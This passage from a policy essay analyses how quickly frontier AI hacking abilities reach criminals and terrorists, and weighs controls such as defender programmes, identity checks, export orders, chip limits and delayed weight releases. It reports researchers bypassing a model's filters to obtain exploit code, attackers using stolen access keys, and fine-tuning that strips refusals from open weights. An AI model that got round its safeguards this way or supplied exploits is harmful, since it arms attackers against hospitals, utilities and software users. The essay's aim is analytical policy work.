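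The argument is less dramatic for hacking because crime is profitable, and many people who want to break into computers have already learned how or hired somebody who can. A new tool therefore mainly helps existing criminals do more. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Attackers may also be in no hurry to adopt the newest abilities. Of the incidents at large British organisations in the year to August 2026, 88% began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts (Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*).

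The made-up example applies better to sabotage that makes no money. Few people have had both the wish and the ability to commit it, and a cheap, capable agent would help those people most.

### Cronin's case

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, argues in *Power to the People* (2020) that open technology reaches violent individuals and that this has changed history before. Governments controlled most of the important military technologies, such as nuclear weapons, during the twentieth century, which Cronin considers unusual. In the late nineteenth century, companies sold new inventions to anyone, and newspapers and pamphlets explained how to use them. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction. In February 1880, Russian revolutionaries set it off beneath the dining room of the Tsar's Winter Palace.

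That lag was 13 years for a physical product that attackers had to buy and carry to the target. According to Cronin, violent groups usually choose technologies that are cheap, simple, portable and already on sale over the most advanced ones. These technologies are often a generation behind the best, and the groups combine them in ways the makers didn't expect. An open-weight model a few months behind the leading models fits this description well.

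Her critics on AI accept some of this. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article in a West Point counterterrorism journal, agrees that terrorists favour cheap, reliable and adaptable technology, and therefore concludes that many of the predicted AI threats are still hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects extremists to use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of ordinary software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Much of the disagreement is about whether AI is reliable yet. A cautious group might well have found Kimi K3 too unreliable in July 2026, but by December GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on a harder test.

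Some direct evidence also suggests that violent groups take up AI early. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports interviews conducted in 2025 and 2026 with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. They said the group had begun using AI years earlier, both in its fighting and in its daily operations. This supports Cronin and counts against the view that such groups are too backward or suspicious to use AI. It is less useful for estimating how quickly new offensive capabilities will spread, because the interviewees relied on memory, Boko Haram is a large organisation, and using a chatbot to plan is much easier than breaking into a power company.

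So Cronin is probably right that a few violent people will get these tools. Because so few want them, their attacks may be rare, but that is not a good reason to lengthen the estimate of how long the tools will take to spread.

### What official and expert forecasts say

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) gave the shortest official timetable in *The AI shift in cyber risk*, published on 22 June 2026. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." Attacks in Britain began to rise less than three months later.

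That looks like a successful forecast, but it was hard to get wrong because the statement didn't say how large the change would be or who would have the new abilities. Its "months" refers to the frontier, where the lag in this estimate would be zero, not to the time criminals need to catch up. The statement would have fit a lag of three months as well as it fits one of 9 to 16 months.

The British assessments are easier to check because they come in a series and use fixed terms for probability. In January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. In May 2025, it expected AI tools to improve attackers' ability to exploit known flaws by 2027 (NCSC). Attackers were using AI on known flaws in autumn 2026, much as the second forecast described and ahead of its 2027 date.

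The latest assessment, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. Constantin reports that the agency thinks it highly likely that attackers will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by then. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means a probability of about 80–90%. The agency also thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations. According to RUSI, the agency's chief also expects attackers to be exploiting known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028.

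These dates are later than the estimate, under which criminals would have April's abilities by the summer of 2027. The dates differ partly because the British forecast is about a harder outcome. Besides a capable model, a gang needs a suitable target and a reason to risk the attention that an attack on a power grid or a hospital brings. The forecast about old technology seems cautious, however, because the attacks of autumn 2026 already met most of its terms, except for "at scale".

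Other forecasts concern terrorism, where the evidence is thinnest. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026) forecasts that AI capabilities will likely begin to spread through both old and new routes. It divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often groups try, how often they succeed and how severe the results are. Its most confident forecast is that groups will succeed more often. The division is useful because a diffusion lag mainly affects how often groups succeed, and a group that gets a better tool doesn't necessarily try more often.

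The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October by researchers including Casper and Juelich, makes nine falsifiable predictions. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, Casper defined a major event as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage (Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). He expects the cause to be either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

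That prediction rules out only a well-guarded closed model, so it will probably come true if such an event happens. The damage threshold is more informative. Some estimates put NotPetya's damage at ten times that sum, and its makers used no AI and apparently weren't trying to kill anyone. An attack like that one, which a state's hackers carried out in 2017, could therefore count as major if terrorists were behind it.

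## Which controls on AI could slow the spread?

If a new hacking ability takes 9 to 16 months to pass from a leading laboratory to criminals, a control on it has to take effect within about a year. Earlier restrictions on supply worked best when there were few suppliers and no easy substitute. Closed AI models meet those conditions only for a few months, until another company publishes the weights of a comparable model. The controls in use in 2026 are mostly meant to extend that period or help defenders use it.

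### A head start for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders without releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

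The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a later Anthropic update under the same title, reports that by 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. GLM-5.3 could still attack every version of Firefox that Mozilla released from mid-September to late October.

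Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was especially slow to repair. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, with these results:

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (175 on the model's rating alone) | 530 |
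| Repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired about 14% of the serious flaws they knew about, partly because they normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Companies working on their own code did better, using a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and health care, which brought it to about 200 members. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools, at least a thousand times the project's membership.

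OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, tries to reach more organisations by working through security companies. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that partners such as IBM and Cisco use its models to protect their customers, who don't get direct access. Mboizi's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI committed $1 billion to six months of subsidised access, training and support. OpenAI is also helping more than 30 open-source projects fix reported flaws, according to ITPro. The flaws Glasswing found piled up at the repair stage, so this help may be more useful than finding additional flaws.

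Both programmes give the laboratories a new power to choose which organisations get access to their models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. A security firm without access has to compete against firms that have it. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI has said it doesn't want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but it has to make such decisions in any programme that vets its members.

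### Checking who the user is

In October, Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access and moved Glasswing's members into the highest. Approved users get the company's strongest models with fewer filters. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals can get only the lowest level, which is for defensive work such as studying malware. They must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission can apply for the middle level. The highest level is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

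Such checks can work while only a few companies have models worth using. Their main weakness is that an attacker can steal an approved user's access or pay somebody to pass the check. Some attackers in 2026 were already using stolen keys or illegal resellers. Anthropic requires members to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December even the lowest level will no longer allow long-lived keys. This makes a stolen key much less useful, but it doesn't protect ordinary accounts, where Anthropic relies on its filters.

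The checks also exclude or delay some honest users. An independent researcher can't get the middle level, however skilled. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Anthropic aims to decide on middle-level applications within two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. Defenders responding to an attack need only the lowest level and should get a decision within two days.

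### The June export order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong filters and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was for selected defenders. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered even the company's foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

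The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass some of Fable 5's filters and get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this. If the finding is correct, the order had the same problem as the limit on American satellite pictures of Israel, because anyone could get the same thing elsewhere.

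On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless programming work more often. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

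Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order, and published its weights on 16 June. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) called it the first open-weight model that felt right as a general agent. It was much weaker at hacking than Anthropic's best models, but for 15 days anyone in the world could download it while the public couldn't use Fable 5. RANE (2026) warned that such restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models.

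The order showed that a government can withdraw a closed model worldwide within hours. That could be very useful if a model proved much more dangerous than its developer thought. On the public evidence, at least, the Amazon report was a poor reason to use this power, and the process gave companies little idea of what would trigger another order. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a legal process with clear rules.

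No such process has appeared. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's unpublished "voluntary" framework amounts to licensing. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Outsiders can't tell whether those decisions prevented any harm.

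### Chips

Advanced chips come closest to meeting the conditions under which the satellite controls worked, because few companies can make them and they have no easy substitute. Companies that want to sell abroad often argue that China will supply the customer if the United States doesn't. In an 80,000 Hours interview about chips for the United Arab Emirates, AI policy specialist Helen Toner agreed with the interviewer's objection that China couldn't make the chips.

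Chip controls restrict who can train a leading model but hardly affect who can use a finished one. Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that they are useless against somebody with eight chips in a basement. They could more realistically limit how many organisations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. They matter for the spread of hacking mainly if they delay the companies that publish the weights of strong models.

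How fast training costs fall gives a rough idea of how long controls could delay a company. If controls double what it pays for computing and its budget stays the same, it has to wait for progress to halve the cost of training a model it could otherwise just afford. That takes about four months at the central rate for chips and methods together, or about nine months at the slower rate found in small training runs. The delay would be shorter if the company could train on the answers of somebody else's model.

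Four to nine months would add a lot to the present lag, but there is no direct evidence that the controls have done so. By AISI's measure, the lag for hacking shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 months while the controls were in force. Lambert had expected open-weight models to fall further behind as American laboratories bought more computing power, and was surprised to find GLM-5.2 only 6.8 months behind Claude Opus 4.5. The lag might have been even shorter without the controls. Toner also told Wiblin that there had been very little agreement on what the controls were for, which makes it hard to judge whether they have worked.

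### Once the weights are public

A closed model's filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with downloaded weights. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights themselves, but anyone who has the weights can often undo it with further training.

AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open-weight models. It says no current approach guarantees safety, but developers can reduce the risk through training, safeguards, auditing and limits on access, especially in combination. Much of this work has to happen before publication, such as having outsiders test the model or releasing it in stages. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning, so it is likely to be difficult to make a model that is good at programming but bad at hacking.

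The best open-weight models still need rented servers, so the companies that own the servers could check their customers. These checks would be weaker than a developer's controls because there are many such companies in many countries, and an attacker can choose the least careful. They will also stop working for models of a given ability once a home computer can run them.

In August 2026, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Axios reports that the company planned to test and strengthen its safety controls during the delay, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and opened a website for reporting them. The site listed more than 2,400 flaws found by GLM models, including over 1,000 serious ones. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication.

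The two-week delay in releasing the weights was too short to give defenders most of the benefit. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw, and users then had to install the repair. If an open-weight model normally arrives five months after the closed one, the delay gave defenders about a tenth more time to prepare. The safety work doesn't seem to have achieved much either, since GLM-5.3 later built browser exploits for Epoch AI's researchers without refusing. The delay is more useful as evidence that a Chinese company will sometimes hold back weights for security reasons.

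### Keeping mathematics secret

A dispute over cryptography in December 2026 tested whether secrecy can still work. In July, Anthropic had published attacks that Mythos Preview helped to find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one against a weakened version of AES. Neither affected systems in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work. The world was already replacing older ciphers with "post-quantum" ones, designed to withstand quantum computers, and attacks would show which replacements to trust.

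The laboratories treated their next findings differently. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, not in any particular program. They don't affect the US post-quantum standards and, according to the companies, are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had already told the government.

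Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei reports that Google had also told the government that its progress was unexpectedly fast. The three companies hadn't broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused their research.

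*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the two companies restricted access to their findings. They also won't publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). But they pointed out that laboratories outside the United States do research too, and said they would move their own systems to post-quantum ciphers in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

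Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, opposes slowing the research but supports careful disclosure. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that attacks by researchers make cryptography stronger, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. HAWK illustrates the benefit because researchers found its weakness before anyone relied on it. If they had paused, people might have used a weak replacement for the old ciphers.

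The NSA's concern is also reasonable. A mathematical method fills only a few pages, so a thief needs to steal it only once, and publishing it now would expose everyone who hasn't switched ciphers. Secrecy is less harmful here than it was for TEMPEST, when the government kept both the attack and the defences secret. This time the NSA has told everyone to switch and published guidance on how.

Even so, the secret probably won't last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, and everyone else now knows there is something to find. Open-weight models match closed ones roughly 8 to 14 months after the closed model's training ends. If the models that found the weaknesses finished training by July 2026, comparable open-weight models would arrive between March and September 2027. The search might still take more computing than most people could afford, but organisations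 that plan to switch in the 2030s face a considerable risk. A temporary limit on publishing the attacks therefore seems easier to justify than a pause in looking for them.

### Restrict access, or prepare for its loss?

The best argument for restricting dangerous capabilities is that a few companies can act much faster than everyone they might endanger. A company can keep its model weights private today, while protecting society requires hundreds of thousands of organisations to repair their software, which will take some of them years. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a company that waits can still publish later. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, described by CyberScoop, that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. If so, each month of delay is valuable,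 and preventing a single attack on a power grid could justify considerable inconvenience.

Toner accepts most of that argument, including the danger of a catastrophic attack, but thinks restriction will fail if it has to last more than a couple of years. Although the cost of training the best model keeps rising, matching any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so a government that wants to keep that ability from criminals has to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin with a few large facilities, but would eventually have to investigate anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

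The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that uranium controls were enormously costly even though nuclear bombs need a rare material. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting the spread of AI capabilities becomes less feasible as more companies develop advanced AI, and that such limits block beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

Toner would instead treat the lag between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could train the staff of power and water companies, build new abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Toner supports lengthening the buffer through limited delays and better forecasts of particular dangerous abilities. Axios' *OpenAI,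 Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar appeal in August, warning that organisations had only months to prepare.

Toner acknowledges that this strategy could fail too. The buffer may be too short, or a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Toner described a lag of "months or years", but AISI now measures 4 to 7 months, which may be too short to complete even one round of repairs.

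The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many people who call for restriction want to delay open releases by a year or two, which is similar to Toner's own view. Even a delay would be hard to arrange, because no single government controls all the companies that publish the weights of strong models. Brookings has published essays by American and Chinese experts on whether their countries could coordinate against misuse by non-state actors. Without an agreement between the two countries, American restrictions can delay the first appearance of a capability, but they can't stop a Chinese company from later publishing a model that has it.

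Controls also burden people who have little say in them. The June order, made in Washington, cut off researchers and companies in every country. A small country that wants to test its power grid with Anthropic's least filtered models has to accept a review involving the US government. Open-weight models give such users an alternative that the developer can't withdraw. They can run one on their own servers, keep their data private and adapt the model to their needs. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research, which requires looking inside the model.

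Open models can also help in emergencies. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards kept leading American models from helping. The break-in had involved OpenAI's models. Filters that can't tell an investigator from an intruder can leave defenders with weaker tools than the attacker.

The record of earlier controls mostly supports Toner about the long run, because restrictions failed once substitutes appeared. Short restrictions did help when a better defence was on the way. If the buffer is about five months, one extra month makes it a fifth longer, but how much that helps depends mainly on how quickly people can repair their software.

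### Faster repairs and proven software

Anthropic advises software makers to publish security fixes sooner and organisations to spend less time testing them before installation. A weekly release schedule can give attackers about five days between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. If users received each fix the same day, attackers would lose nearly all of that time, and even a much better model would help them little.

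Faster repair can't protect old equipment that no longer gets updates, however, and it does nothing about flaws that only the attacker knows of.

Formal verification could help with unknown flaws. It means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it should do, with a separate program checking each step of the proof. Unlike a test, which can show only that software worked on the examples somebody tried, a proof can cover every possible input. If the proof rules out a type of flaw, even a much stronger model will find none of that type to exploit. AES gives similar protection against attackers who try every key.

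Until recently, proving mathematically that software is correct took too much work for most products. In 2009, researchers completed a proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel. It took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, while a modern browser has tens of millions. AI models can now write proofs that a computer can check, which should reduce the work. Small components that many products share would be the most useful place to start, because one proof could protect all of those products.

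A proof that software is correct depends on an accurate description of what the software should do, and it normally assumes that the hardware works correctly. A verified program could still leak its secrets through radio signals or let in somebody with a stolen password. Replacing the old software that attackers were exploiting in autumn 2026 would also take years, so formal verification can do little for organisations whose buffer ends in 2027.
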